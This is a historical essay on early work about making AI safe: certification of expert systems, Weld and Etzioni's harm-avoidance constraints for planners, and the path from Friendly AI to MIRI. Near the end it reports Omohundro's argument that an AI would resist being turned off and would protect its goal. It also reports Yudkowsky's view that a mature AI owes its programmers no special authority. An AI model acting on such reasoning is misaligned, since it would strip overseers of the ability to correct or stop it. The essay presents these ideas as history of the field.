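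Finally, a later writer may apply a modern label to earlier work. In the interview *John Fox on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2014) described Fox as having spent many years studying "AI safety issues". The description is fair, but it is evidence of how Muehlhauser used the term in 2014, not that Fox used it in the 1990s.

### What certification takes for granted

Certification is an authority's formal decision that a system is safe enough to use. To get it, engineers normally need a specification that covers every situation the system will meet, good grounds to predict that the system will do what the specification requires, and tests showing that it will do so in time. Expert systems and neural networks made all three requirements harder to meet, although not equally.

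Summerfield started from the informal idea that a safe computer system gives the correct output for every possible input, but he found this unsatisfactory because it doesn't define "correct". If "correct" means that the output matches the specification, then safety depends on the specification being right.

For a simple controller, an engineer can write that a cooling valve must open above 80 degrees and close below 60, and a colleague can check whether those numbers are sensible. The rules of an expert system come from specialists, who describe the cases they remember and the reasons they are aware of. There is usually no separate, complete list of right answers to check the rules against. With a neural network, the nearest thing to a specification may be the set of examples that engineers trained it on. If none of the examples includes a broken temperature sensor, nobody has specified what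 the network should do when one breaks.

Designers can also rely on assumptions about the surroundings without noticing them. Chris Harper, then a doctoral student in robot design at the University of the West of England, described early mobile robots in his 2000 paper *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*. The robots built a model of the world from their sensors, planned a series of actions and then carried it out. This worked quite well with plain blocks in rooms with walls of a single colour. Outdoors, among everyday objects, the robots failed almost completely and either stood still or bumped into things. They had succeeded earlier largely because the rooms had been carefully prepared.

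**Predictable behaviour.** Engineers can't usually test every combination of inputs. Forty yes-or-no sensors have 2⁴⁰ possible combinations of readings, or about 1.1 trillion, which would take about 35 years to test at a thousand per second. With an ordinary program, an engineer avoids this by reading the code. If the code treats every temperature above 80 degrees the same way, a few tests can cover that whole range.

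An engineer can also read the rules of an expert system, and each may look sensible. But one rule's conclusion can trigger another rule, so adding a rule for an unusual case may change the result in a case that used to work. A neural network is even harder to check because it has no written rules. Its behaviour depends on many numerical weights, none of which means much by itself.

Programs that continue to learn raise a separate difficulty. In *Part 1: Autonomous Systems and Safety*, Winfield (2017) wrote that safety assurance assumes a certified system will never change, but learning changes a system's behaviour, so the certificate no longer applies once the system has learned something. He thought this was a very good reason why aircraft autopilots don't learn. Engineers can avoid the problem by training the program first, switching the learning off and certifying the result. The program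 then loses the ability to adapt, which may have been the reason for choosing a learning program, and the engineers still have to work out what it will do.

**Response times.** In hard real-time control, a late answer is a failure even if it is correct. Suppose a relief valve must open within 200 milliseconds of a pressure rise. An expert system finds rules that match the current situation, applies them, and then looks for further rules that match the new conclusions, so the number of steps depends on the data. It might nearly always take 20 milliseconds but take two seconds in a rare case where many sensors raise an alarm together, which is when the valve matters most. Engineers need a limit that the program will never exceed, and an average time doesn't give them one.

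Jones and Rodd's proposal addressed this problem. Their architecture included a compiler that translates the knowledge base's rules before the system runs, which leaves a simpler program that is easier to time. It also provided for redundancy, which helps if one copy of the software crashes or hangs. Redundancy helps less against a bad rule, because two copies with the same bad rule will produce the same result.

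Neural networks have more predictable response times. A basic trained network carries out the same multiplications and additions for every input, so the time it takes hardly varies. Engineers can easily measure this time and predict to the millisecond when an answer will arrive, but they may still have little idea what the answer will be.

### Harper and the advice to leave AI out

Harper wrote his paper in response to an argument among safety engineers on a University of York mailing list between about 29 September and 2 October 2000. Ken Frith, whose clients wanted to use AI in safety-related systems, started the argument. The idea of applying formal proofs to something that keeps learning did not appeal to him.

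For engineers who had to deal with such a request immediately, Harper repeated the advice of several people on the list:

1. Redesign the system without the AI.
2. If the customer won't accept that, isolate the AI, or fit an interlock made of conventional parts that can block a dangerous action.
3. If neither is possible, withdraw from the project.

The last step might expose the engineer to a lawsuit for breach of contract. Peter Ladkin, another contributor, replied that professional codes do not require engineers to accept a contract for the impossible, and do require them to tell the customer that it is impossible. This is a rather discouraging practical answer to Rodd's question, but the second step allows a good deal of AI into hazardous places, provided that some simpler device can prevent the harm. That works well for a chemical reactor, where cutting off the feed is usually safe,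 but less well for an aircraft, which cannot simply stop in flight.

Harper thought researchers had made the problem harder than necessary by expecting the wrong kind of proof. Formal methods use mathematics to show that a program matches its specification, but they can't show whether the specification describes safe behaviour. Harper argued that this is a question about the world, and that people can settle it only as they settle scientific questions, by testing a theory repeatedly and relying on it for as long as it survives. He pointed out that airliners still use control laws based on Newton's physics, although Einstein's is more complete.

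The comparison is helpful, but it makes AI seem better understood than it was. Physicists know roughly where Newton's theory stops being accurate, and no airliner flies fast enough for the error to matter. Nobody knew as much about where a given theory of intelligent behaviour would fail. Harper accepted that the theory was lacking and wanted safety researchers to spend more of their effort on it.

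### One failure in a billion hours

Harper also examined where the numerical targets for aircraft come from. European guidance at the time started from an estimate of about one fatal accident for every million flying hours. About ten per cent of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's own systems. Assuming that a new aircraft has about a hundred possible system failures that could each cause a disaster, the limit for each of them is:

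(1 accident per 1,000,000 hours × 10%) ÷ 100 = 1 failure per 1,000,000,000 hours

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate this by flying one aircraft. Even a thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 114 years. For conventional equipment, engineers rely on other evidence, such as the known failure rates of parts and an analysis of how they fit together.

Harper noticed that the calculation assumes a human pilot. The remaining ninety per cent of accidents come from human error, bad weather and similar causes. The guidance leaves these out because it treats dealing with the outside world as the pilot's job, so the equipment only has to carry out the pilot's commands accurately. Once an automatic system issues its own commands, it can make the kinds of mistake that pilots make, and a target based on the other ten per cent may no longer make sense.

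The figures also imply that a program could miss the target and still make flying much safer, though Harper didn't point this out. Suppose a program took over the pilot's work and caused one fatal accident every ten million hours, a hundred times the target rate. Human error, weather and the other outside causes together account for about nine fatal accidents in that time, so if the program eliminated those, it would prevent about nine accidents for each one it caused. Whether such a program counts as "safe AI" depends on whether people compare it with a piece of equipment or with the pilot it replaces.

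Harper doubted that an autonomous system could ever meet the one-in-a-billion target. He added in a footnote that, on one definition, any system that generates commands on its own initiative is intelligent. Existing automatic flight systems would then count as AI, and anyone who said that AI cannot be certified would have to explain how those systems had been certified.

### The accident at Warsaw

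Harper's main example of the limits of automatic control was an accident at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in severe weather and ran off the end of the runway. He relied on internet material and his memory of news reports, and he invited corrections, so his account is a better guide to his argument than to the exact causes of the accident.

According to Harper, air traffic control had misinformed the pilots about the speed and direction of the wind, so they set up the landing with the wrong speed and bank angle. The aircraft touched down too fast and its wings were still producing a lot of lift, which kept its weight from settling evenly on the wheels.

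Sensors measured that weight on the wheels, and the control logic held back the wheel brakes and the ground spoilers, panels that act as an airbrake, until the aircraft had settled. Neither came on for a considerable part of the landing run, and by the time they did, there was too little runway left.

There was a good reason for the delay. If the brakes grip unevenly at high speed, an aircraft can veer off the side of the runway, which is just as dangerous as running off the end. The pilots might also have been able to take off and try to land again. Harper concluded that the system had acted correctly and that its design contained no flaw.

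That verdict is somewhat generous, and it seems just as reasonable to say that the specification had a gap. The designers had used weight on the wheels as a sign that the aircraft was safely down, but at Warsaw the aircraft was on the runway without enough weight on its wheels. If the designers had thought of this combination of speed, wind and bank angle, they might have set a lower threshold or let the pilots overrule the logic. Either way, the accident would still have happened even if engineers had proved that the program matched its specification.

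The braking logic was also not AI in any ordinary sense, since it followed a fixed rule and learned nothing. This limits what the accident can show about expert systems or neural networks. But if capable designers can overlook a case when the rule has only a few conditions, they are likely to overlook more when there are hundreds of rules, or none that anyone can read. Kurd, Kelly and colleagues later described the general problem that engineers put bounds on a control function to prevent the hazards they know about, but a change in operating conditions can make those bounds wrong.

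Harper drew a different lesson, that the environment sets a minimum level of risk which no improvement to the program can remove. A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose that freak conditions cause one accident every ten million hours whatever the program does:

| Accidents caused by the program's own failures, per ten million hours | Total accidents per ten million hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
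| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 |

The first tenfold improvement nearly halves the total, but the second reduces it by only about eight per cent. Harper suggested that it may not be worth pushing a program's own failure rate below roughly a tenth of the environmental risk. This is sensible for the program, but the environmental risk can be reduced too. By Harper's own account, accurate information about the wind would have prevented the accident at Warsaw without any change to the aircraft.

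### Fox's medical systems and Nordland's question

John Fox worked on AI for doctors, where the conditions are easier in some ways. A program that recommends a treatment usually has minutes rather than milliseconds to respond, and a doctor can reject its advice. Medicine also has written guidelines, which are closer to a specification than what an engineer learns from interviewing plant operators.

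Fox and his team developed PROforma, which the introduction to Muehlhauser's interview describes as arguably the first formal computer language for modelling clinical decisions and processes. In 1996 the European Federation of Medical Informatics gave them a gold medal for it. A formal language has exact rules about what each statement means. If a guideline says in English that a patient should have a blood test "before treatment continues", two doctors might disagree about which treatment it means. Anyone writing the guideline in a formal language has to specify the treatment, and a computer can then look for steps that contradict each other or that no patient would reach. The computer can't tell whether the recommended dose is right, so a person still has to get the specification right, as with a formal proof of a controller.

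Fox wrote a book with Subrata Das, Fox and Das (2000), *Safe and sound*, subtitled "Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications". Fox (2001), *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, a message announcing the book to AI researchers, described it as combining methods from expert systems, software engineering, logic programming and automated planning. The book also discussed the risks and benefits of AI technologies. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote the foreword, and MIT Press and the press of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence published the book. Rodd had addressed control engineers, while Fox was taking the subject to people who built AI. This makes Fox important to the history of how the two groups met, even though he used neither "safe AI" nor "AI safety" in his titles.

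A doctor's power to reject the advice is a safeguard only if the doctor has the time and knowledge to notice a mistake, and people are most likely to want advice when they are short of both. Users of a program that is nearly always right also get little practice in disagreeing with it. Good had described a similar problem in 1970, in which people gradually stop questioning a machine's sensible recommendations, but a hospital could face this problem with an ordinary expert system.

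In 2004 Odd Nordland asked Rodd's question again in the title "Can Artificial Intelligence Be Safe?" Nordland singled out systems that use feedback on their past behaviour to change how they react to the same input, so that they seem to be learning from their mistakes. This is desirable in a chess program, which can lose games without hurting anyone, but a railway signalling system's first mistake might cause a collision. Designers can let the system make its mistakes in a simulator, but then its safety depends on how closely the simulator resembles the railway, much as the early robots depended on their tidy rooms.

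Engineers are still working on this problem. Ruess and Burton say safety engineering has reached a turning point, because it traditionally dealt with deterministic systems that did not evolve and worked in well-defined surroundings. Rushby, who wrote his NASA report in 1988, returned to the subject in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). The paper sets out the classical principles for assuring computer systems that pose significant risks, then considers how to apply them to AI and machine learning.

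The table lists the early titles and phrases in order, including those that look relevant but refer to something else. Only Rodd's contains the exact words "safe AI".

| Year | Author | Exact words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Nejdl and colleagues | "Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems" | AI as a tool for keeping other equipment safe |
| 1991 | Malcolm | "Safety critical aspects of real-time expert systems" | The safety of expert systems in critical uses |
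| 1994 | Zerkani and Baker | "Artificial Intelligence In Safety Engineering" | AI as a tool for safety engineers |
| September 1994 | Summerfield | "Are 'Safe' Computer Systems Possible?" | The correctness of ordinary software |
| December 1994 | M. G. Rodd, in the IFAC volume | "Safe AI – is this possible?" | Very probably, AI dependable enough for industrial control |
| 2000 | Fox and Das | "Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications" | The safe use of AI in fields such as medicine |
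| 2000 | Harper | "Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications" | How to design and certify AI whose failure could kill |
| 2001 | Fox | "Safety in AI decision making and planning systems" | The safety of AI that makes decisions and plans |
| 2004 | Nordland | "Can Artificial Intelligence Be Safe?" | Whether AI, including systems that learn, can be safe |

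## Harm avoidance as a rule for software agents

Rodd and his colleagues worked on machinery already known to be dangerous. In the year of Rodd's keynote, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two AI researchers at the University of Washington, asked how a program that ran on an ordinary computer and used commands any user could type could obey orders without doing harm along the way. They presented their paper, *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, to AI researchers rather than safety engineers, at AAAI, the American national conference on AI.

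Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni were building a "softbot", or software robot, which took a request from a person and carried it out with Unix commands, e-mail and file transfers. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, compared it to a table saw, which is useful but can cut through a tendon. They thought the greatest danger came from the softbot's main selling point, its ability to work out for itself how to achieve a goal.

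### What a planner does

The softbot did this with a planner, a program that looks for a series of actions leading to a goal. A planner needs a description of the present situation, a goal, and a list of possible actions. The list gives each action's preconditions, which must be true before the agent can act, and its effects, which are the changes the action makes.

In an example from *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024), an agent is indoors behind a locked door and doesn't have the key. Its goal is to be outside with the key. The planner can achieve this in three actions: get the key, unlock the door and leave.

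The plan achieves the goal but leaves the door unlocked, because the goal didn't mention the door. Etzioni and Weld argued more generally that a planner can be sound, meaning that its plans always achieve the goal, and still be unsafe, because plans that achieve the same goal can have different side effects.

Weld and Etzioni gave two examples. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A softbot told to bring disk use below 90 per cent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

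### Four questions about harm

Weld and Etzioni took four questions from Asimov's First Law, which covers harm through inaction as well as through action:

1. How should one formalise the notion of harm?
2. How can an agent avoid harmful actions without needing an impractical amount of computation?
3. What should an agent do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm?
4. When should an agent stop a human from harming herself?

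They first considered some existing methods. A designer could give the agent a utility function, a score for every possible state of the world. But the agent would then be looking for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine every possible plan. The agent could also try to prove before each action that it was harmless, but this would also take too much computation. Designers could instead engineer safe reactions by hand, but they would have to redo this for every goal and for every user with a different idea of harm.

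Weld and Etzioni therefore gave up on a general theory of harm. In their scheme, people list particular conditions that matter to them, and the planner checks each action against the list. They claimed only that this showed what sort of technical problems Asimov's law raises, not that it was the right way to formalise the law.

### Conditions the agent may not disturb

Their first device is the "dont-disturb" constraint, for things the agent must never do. Let W₀ be the description of the world before the plan starts, and Wⱼ the description after step j. Let C be the protected condition, and θ a way of filling in its blanks, such as the name of a particular file. A plan of n steps satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j from 1 to n and every θ:

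if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means "implies". Anything that met the condition at the start must still meet it after every step. Weld and Etzioni call an agent "safe" when it guarantees to keep all its dont-disturb constraints. These constraints override direct orders, so the agent should refuse any order it can't carry out without breaking one of them.

The constraint doesn't require the agent to fix what was already wrong. If the condition is that all of a user's files are private and one of them is readable at the start, the agent may leave that one alone, but it may not expose any others. So an agent can satisfy any number of dont-disturb constraints by doing nothing, which means they never conflict. Ordinary rules of the form "keep this true" can contradict each other, and no general procedure can always detect when they do.

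Weld and Etzioni's guarantee is absolute, unlike safety in the ISO/IEC sense, but it covers only the listed conditions and holds only if the agent's description of the world is right.

### Clearing the disk, with and without the constraint

Weld and Etzioni worked through the disk example with this constraint:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and f stands for any file. Every file that exists at the start must still exist or be on a backup tape.

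Suppose the disk is 92 per cent full, and deleting one large document, paper.tex, would bring it down to 89. A planner without the constraint can finish in one step with the Unix delete command, *rm*. With the constraint, it first tests the effects of that command. Deletion makes "paper.tex is a file" false, and since the document isn't on tape either, the whole condition would become false. The planner then has four possible repairs:

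1. **Disavow.** If the threatening effect was already true at the start, the planner can ignore it. That doesn't help here, because paper.tex existed at the start.
2. **Confront.** Some actions do damage only in certain circumstances. Moving a file, for example, may overwrite another file only if the two have the same name, so the planner could first make sure that they don't. Deletion removes the file in any circumstances, so this repair fails too.
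3. **Evade.** The planner can make another part of the condition true. If it copies paper.tex to tape, it may then delete the original.
4. **Refuse.** The planner can reject the action and look for another way to free the space.

The third repair works, and the agent's plan becomes "copy, then delete":

| Plan | After this step | Is paper.tex a file? | Is it on tape? | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
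| Without the constraint | Start | Yes | No | Yes |
| | Delete | No | No | No |
| With the constraint | Start | Yes | No | Yes |
| | Copy to tape | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Delete | No | Yes | Yes |

If there were no tape drive, the agent would have to refuse the deletion and try something else. This improves on the interlock that Harper's colleagues recommended, which can block an action but can't find a safer one.

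The test takes little computation. Its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint, so checking an action with ten effects against a constraint with four parts takes about forty comparisons. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Rejecting actions leaves fewer plans to examine, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe one, and might never stop.

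### Tidying up afterwards

Some conditions matter only at the end. If a user asks for a printout of a compressed file, the agent has to uncompress it first. A dont-disturb constraint on compressed files would forbid that step, although nobody minds as long as the agent compresses the file again. Weld and Etzioni's second device, the "restore" constraint, covers such cases. A plan satisfies restore(C) for a goal G if, for every θ:

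if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Here Wₙ is the world after the last step, and ¬ means "not". Anything that met the condition at the start must meet it again at the end, unless the goal requires otherwise. An agent that respects all such constraints is "tidy".

The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness, in this case "uncompress, print". It then checks that plan against the restore constraints and adds clean-up goals, which gives "uncompress, print, compress". If it can't achieve a clean-up goal, it drops that goal and goes on to the next. Orders therefore take priority over restore constraints but not over dont-disturb constraints, and this ranking is Weld and Etzioni's answer to their third question.

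The formal definition is slightly stricter than the ranking they intended. They thought an agent should obey a command even if the only way to do so left one file uncompressed. But under the definition, a mess is acceptable only when the mess is part of the goal itself, so an agent that obeyed this command would still count as untidy.

Because it works in two phases, the planner can also miss a tidy solution. If two actions would both achieve the goal but only one makes a mess that can't be cleaned up, the planner may choose that one in the first phase and detect the problem too late. Weld and Etzioni reported that this didn't happen in the cases they examined, because most actions in software and in kitchens are easy to reverse. They based this on a few cases rather than a test, and their July article described the safety ideas as preliminary and not yet implemented.

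They left two other qualities largely unsolved. A "thrifty" agent would use as few valuable resources as possible, but it might have to compare every possible plan to find the thriftiest. A "vigilant" agent would stop people from harming themselves, the subject of their fourth question. They suggested adding a name to each constraint to show whose violations the agent should prevent, whether only its own or also Sam's or everyone's. But they saw that a vigilant agent might clear up while Sam was still working, that users would probably find it extremely annoying, and that it might spend all its time looking for dangers instead of doing useful work.

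Designers of real robots have since dropped this half of the First Law for a related reason. *AutoRT* (2024) describes a system that uses large AI models to direct many robots, under a "robot constitution" adapted from Asimov. Its designers removed the words "through inaction" because the robots could do only a limited range of things and the designers didn't want to bias them towards doing nothing. Below the general laws they added specific prohibitions, such as a ban on touching sharp objects, which are closer to Weld and Etzioni's lists than to Asimov's laws.

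### Whether anyone can write the list

This scheme depends on somebody listing the right conditions. The constraint in the disk example requires paper.tex to remain a file but doesn't cover its contents. If the planner has a command that empties a file without deleting it, it can free the space by emptying paper.tex and still satisfy the constraint at every step. A user could add a constraint on the file's contents, but would have to think of it first.

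Clarke had examined the same difficulty a few months earlier, in two articles for *Computer* magazine in December 1993 and January 1994. He treated Asimov's stories as a thought experiment about a design and asked whether the design could work. Weld and Etzioni don't cite his articles.

Clarke's first objection was that a robot has to decide who counts as human and what counts as harm. Whoever programs it could base the definition of a human on skin colour, height or accent. In one story, a mind-reading robot treats disappointment as an injury and so tells people whatever they want to hear. Even with both terms defined, the robot needs judgement, because the First Law gives no way to choose, for instance, between a likely minor injury to one person and an unlikely serious injury to another.

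He also found that Asimov's robots obey rules that the Three Laws don't contain, such as a duty to do the work they were built for. Adding the missing rules brought the total to seven laws, including one against helping to build robots that aren't subject to the laws. He expected any real attempt to agree on such laws to be a political process that would end in "fuzzy generalities" instead of a specification a programmer could use.

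Asimov's stories show that his rules fail, but they don't establish Clarke's broader conclusion that a set of rules can't reliably constrain robots. Weld and Etzioni's constraints do reliably constrain an agent, as long as their assumptions hold, because they replace the word "harm" with conditions that a program can check. Clarke's analysis does show the drawback of replacing a short law with a list of conditions. The law is too vague to program, but it covers every harm, including those the list's writer forgot.

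A later approach reduces what people have to remember. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divided the features of an agent's surroundings into those it may change, those that are locked, and those nobody has told it about. The agent treats the unknown features as locked until it has asked. Asking about everything would be tedious, so it works out which features could affect its choice of plan, then picks a few questions to limit how much it could lose by not having asked different ones. In their example, a robot on its way to a switch might ask whether it may dirty a carpet, but wouldn't ask about a box it would never need to move.

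### Whether the agent can foresee what it does

Weld and Etzioni made the usual assumptions of classical planning, that the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state, that only the agent changes the world, and that every action has completely predictable effects. They regarded weakening these assumptions as the most important open problem.

The softbot itself didn't meet them. In July, Etzioni and Weld wrote that its knowledge of people on the internet was bound to be "radically incomplete". When a user asked it to send budget memos to "Mitchell at CMU", it had to look up how many Mitchells worked at Carnegie Mellon University and, if necessary, ask which one the user meant. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein consider incomplete models inevitable for systems that work outside controlled settings (*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, 2022).

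Incomplete knowledge makes the agent clumsy and also weakens the constraint. The definition protects a condition only if the agent's initial description implies it, so it doesn't forbid the agent to destroy a file that the description omits. Zhang and colleagues instead locked every feature of unknown status by default, but their agent still needs a complete model of how its actions change those features.

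The assumption that nothing else acts on the world also leaves out accidents caused by the combined actions of several agents. Clarke describes a story in which a person tells one robot to put a chemical into a glass of milk and a second robot to serve the milk. The drinker dies, and neither robot knew it was doing harm.

### Pynadath and Tambe's response

Even an agent with a perfect list has a problem if it can't be certain of the results of its actions. Suppose one tape copy in a thousand fails without anybody noticing, and the agent copies 200 files to tape and deletes the originals. The chance of losing at least one file is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. An agent that must never lose a file could therefore delete nothing unless somebody decided what chance of loss was acceptable, and Weld and Etzioni's definition does not provide for an acceptable chance of loss.

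*Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) brought safety constraints into a framework that includes probabilities. Pynadath and Tambe were working on adjustable autonomy, which *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes as an agent varying how much it decides for itself, typically by handing control to a human user in key situations.

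Their framework was the Markov decision process, a model that gives each possible result of an action a probability and a reward. An algorithm then computes a policy, a choice of action for every situation, that maximises the expected total reward.

A made-up case shows why someone might want to add constraints. An agent is deciding whether to cancel a meeting because its user is late, and it estimates a 70 per cent chance that he won't come. Cancelling is worth 10 points if he was never going to arrive and costs 15 if he was, while waiting is worth nothing either way:

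0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5

The agent cancels, since 2.5 is more than zero. But the user may not trust the agent's probabilities or its points, and may want a guarantee that it will never cancel a meeting without asking. Pynadath and Tambe argued that people want such guarantees, which may go beyond what the agent calculates to be best. They defined four types of constraint that forbid or require certain behaviour, and changed the standard algorithm so that the policy it produces must obey them.

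They proved that the new algorithm was correct and reported results from a real deployment, neither of which Weld and Etzioni had offered. This answers the objection that a First Law can work only in a world without chance, but not the objection about the list, because a person still has to write the constraints. The proof also covers only the model, so if the designers have the probabilities wrong, the agent may get into trouble more often than expected.

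### Whether it founded a line of research

Weld and Etzioni credited earlier work by Robert Wilensky and Marc Luria on conflicts between goals, and by Kristian Hammond and colleagues on "clean up plans". They also made a small connection between AI research and safety engineering by citing Nancy Leveson's survey of software safety and asking how the safety of agents related to it, though they didn't try to answer that question.

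Research on side effects became active much later, after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed them as a problem in 2016. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) gives examples of this research from 2018 onward, nearly all of which use Markov decision processes or something similar.

Zhang and colleagues don't cite the 1994 paper, though they had good reason to. Their locked features closely resemble dont-disturb constraints. They also discuss "revertible" features, such as a door that the agent may open but must close again by the end, which is the same idea as a restore constraint. They do cite a 2012 paper that Weld co-wrote on another subject, and they took their example from "Concrete Problems".

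*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) doesn't discuss Weld and Etzioni either. This omission is more surprising, because Klassen and colleagues worked on classical planning and published at the same conference as Weld and Etzioni, 28 years later. They wrote that goals which leave out something important seemed to be "an overlooked topic" in the classical planning literature, although Weld and Etzioni had written about such goals.

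Their method is new in that it doesn't need a list of protected conditions. In its simplest form, the planner counts every change that the goal doesn't require and looks for the plan with the fewest. A more ambitious version counts the goals that other agents can no longer reach. In one test, a robot truck leaked oil that blocked a beaver and a raccoon. An ordinary plan made three of the animals' goals unreachable. The new method reduced this to one, but planning took 38 seconds instead of half a second.

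*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) also avoids a handmade list, by rewarding an agent for preserving its ability to carry out tasks somebody might set it later. This would close the loophole in the disk example if the possible later tasks included printing paper.tex, which the agent couldn't do with an empty file.

Neither of these two papers cites Weld and Etzioni, though both had more reason to than most. This suggests that later researchers rediscovered the problem independently, but two papers can't represent a whole literature, and others may well cite the work. Even the 2016 paper on research priorities discusses only Weld and Etzioni's warning, not their constraints. Their call to arms drew at least one direct technical response, from Pynadath and Tambe, but there is little sign that it started the later research on side effects.

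## From Friendly AI to AI safety, 2000 to 2016

Thirty years after Good called for an association to consider the consequences of ultraintelligent machines, three people founded a similar organisation, but they intended to build such a machine themselves. Between 2000 and 2016, writers around this organisation and researchers who joined them later called their subject Friendly AI, AI safety engineering, alignment and AI safety. Some of these changes of name also changed what the subject covered, while others mainly affected who was willing to discuss it.

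### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, quotes the main purpose the institute gave on its tax forms: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Burden et al. describe this mission as building "safe advanced AI", which is a fair paraphrase for readers today, although the institute wrote "Friendly" rather than "safe".

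The term "Friendly AI" is about as old as the institute. In a mailing-list post of 18 April 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky reminded readers that he had taken time off the previous September to write "a small subpaper" with that name. The subpaper had since grown to more than twice the length of the rest of the work it was part of. He released the finished version on 15 June 2001 as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.

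Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. In his glossary, the term can also mean a system designed to act this way, or the field that studies how to design one. The field was tiny, and his list of web pages specifically about Friendly AI had two entries, including one that criticised the other.

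Friendliness differs from obedience, because a Friendly machine does what people ask only if it doesn't hurt anyone else. Once it has matured, its programmers should have no special authority over it, and it should refuse any request from them that it would refuse from a stranger. Yudkowsky also wanted benevolence to be the machine's own goal, rather than something imposed on a machine with other goals. His model was Martin Luther King rather than "some lumbering robot".

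Friendliness also differs from harmlessness. An agent that does nothing satisfies all of Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints, but it isn't Friendly, because it benefits nobody. A Friendly machine might also do something that a simple rule against harm would forbid. Yudkowsky asked whether a doctor is unfriendly if he gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has asked to die and given informed consent. He thought killing would usually be unFriendly but that there could be extenuating circumstances.

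This leaves the problem of deciding what counts as benevolent. Yudkowsky replied that if 95 per cent of people agree that an AI shouldn't wipe out humanity, the programmers have at least one definite target. For harder cases, he imagined a planet whose inhabitants fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller could find out which side is safer and settle the dispute. The example works because the factions disagree only about a fact, whereas people who disagree about assisted dying may agree on all the facts.

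Yudkowsky's more ambitious answer was that the machine should treat its goals as hypotheses about Friendliness and its programmers' statements as evidence. It could then correct the programmers' mistakes, as a scientist corrects a faulty reading. A scientist can check one thermometer against another, but it is less clear what the machine would check a moral claim against. Yudkowsky pointed to the mental processes that all humans share and use to form their personal philosophies, which suggests where to look but not how to measure anything. Under his later proposal, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", a machine would act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster". Burden et al. note that he didn't settle how much people would have to agree.

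Yudkowsky didn't expect to be able to restrain a superhuman machine by force, so he relied on its goals. He compared a Friendly machine to Gandhi, who could have chosen to become evil but had no reason to, because he cared about people and evil would have hurt them. Likewise, a Friendly machine able to rewrite its own goals would recognise that making them unFriendly was itself unFriendly. Good goals might therefore last, but bad goals would last for the same reason, so the programmers would need to get the goals right early.

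He did include some precautions that an ordinary engineer would recognise. A "flight recorder" would keep a permanent record of everything that went into the machine, and under "controlled ascent" the machine would slow its own improvement if it was outpacing its programmers' guidance.

### When the institute changed course

In 2001 the institute wanted advanced AI to arrive sooner, provided it was Friendly. Yudkowsky argued against regulation because he expected lawmakers to adopt unworkable rules, and against giving up AI research because he thought somebody would always continue it. He preferred "selective support", his term for picking the technology one likes and accelerating it. The institute had already launched its own Friendly AI project.

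The institute, now called MIRI, later stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and concentrated on its dangers. MIRI dates the change to 2000–2003, when Yudkowsky realised that aligning such machines with human values would be a problem. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the purpose on the institute's tax forms didn't change until 2007. Burden et al. say the exact date of the change is unclear.

These dates may describe different events. By June 2001 Yudkowsky had recognised the problem and written a book-length work about it, but the institute still planned to build the machine. If the turn means giving up that plan, it probably came between mid-2001 and 2007. A tax form is a poor guide to the exact year, because an organisation can change its work well before it updates its paperwork.

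Sources also disagree about the date of the new name. Burden et al. give 2012 and MIRI gives 2013. MIRI's date is probably more reliable because it was the organisation being renamed.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Anyone who raised Friendly AI with a sceptical researcher first had to explain what benevolence in a machine would be. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, found a way to begin somewhere else. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a machine with a perfectly harmless goal could still behave harmfully. He presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of tasks as people can. The transcript of his ten-minute talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses a robot that only wants to play chess. The argument runs as follows:

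1. An intelligent system has a goal and takes the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. It doesn't matter what the goal is or how engineers built the system.
2. If the system can improve its own software, it will do better at its goal from then on, so it has a reason to improve itself.
3. If its goal changed by accident, it would spend its whole future pursuing the wrong thing, so it has a reason to protect its goal.
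4. If somebody turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to prevent that.
5. More space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it has a reason to acquire them, and no built-in reason to care whom it hurts.

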